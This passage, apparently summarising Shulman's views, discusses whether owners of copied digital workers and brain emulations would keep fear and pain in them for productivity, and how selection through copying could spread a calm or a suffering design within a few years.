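Fear prevents ten times as much loss as it causes when a digital agent has no backups, but causes more than 600 times as much as it prevents when the agent has them. Fear becomes worthwhile again if the agent's owner has to pay for the damage its accidents do to other people.

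Even then, a calmer agent might get more done, because it would take the same precautions without the distraction of pain and fear. The owners Shulman describes would look for whatever state of mind produced the most work, then run millions of copies of a worker in that state. The state might be rested concentration, but it could also be the alertness of someone close to a deadline. If the most productive state were a miserable one, the copies would be miserable too.

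Selection could act on small differences within a few years. If a calmer design had a 1% advantage in each round of copying, it could grow from one in a million to half of the population in about 1,400 rounds, or less than four years with daily copying. A design in agony would spread just as fast if the agony gave it the same advantage.

Designers who build digital minds from scratch can look for a system of motivation without extreme pain. Emulations would start as copies of human brains, including the human capacity for agony, and Shulman expects most alterations to such brains to do damage. Owners might therefore leave that capacity in place for a long time, even if it had no use, rather than risk harming workers who were already profitable.
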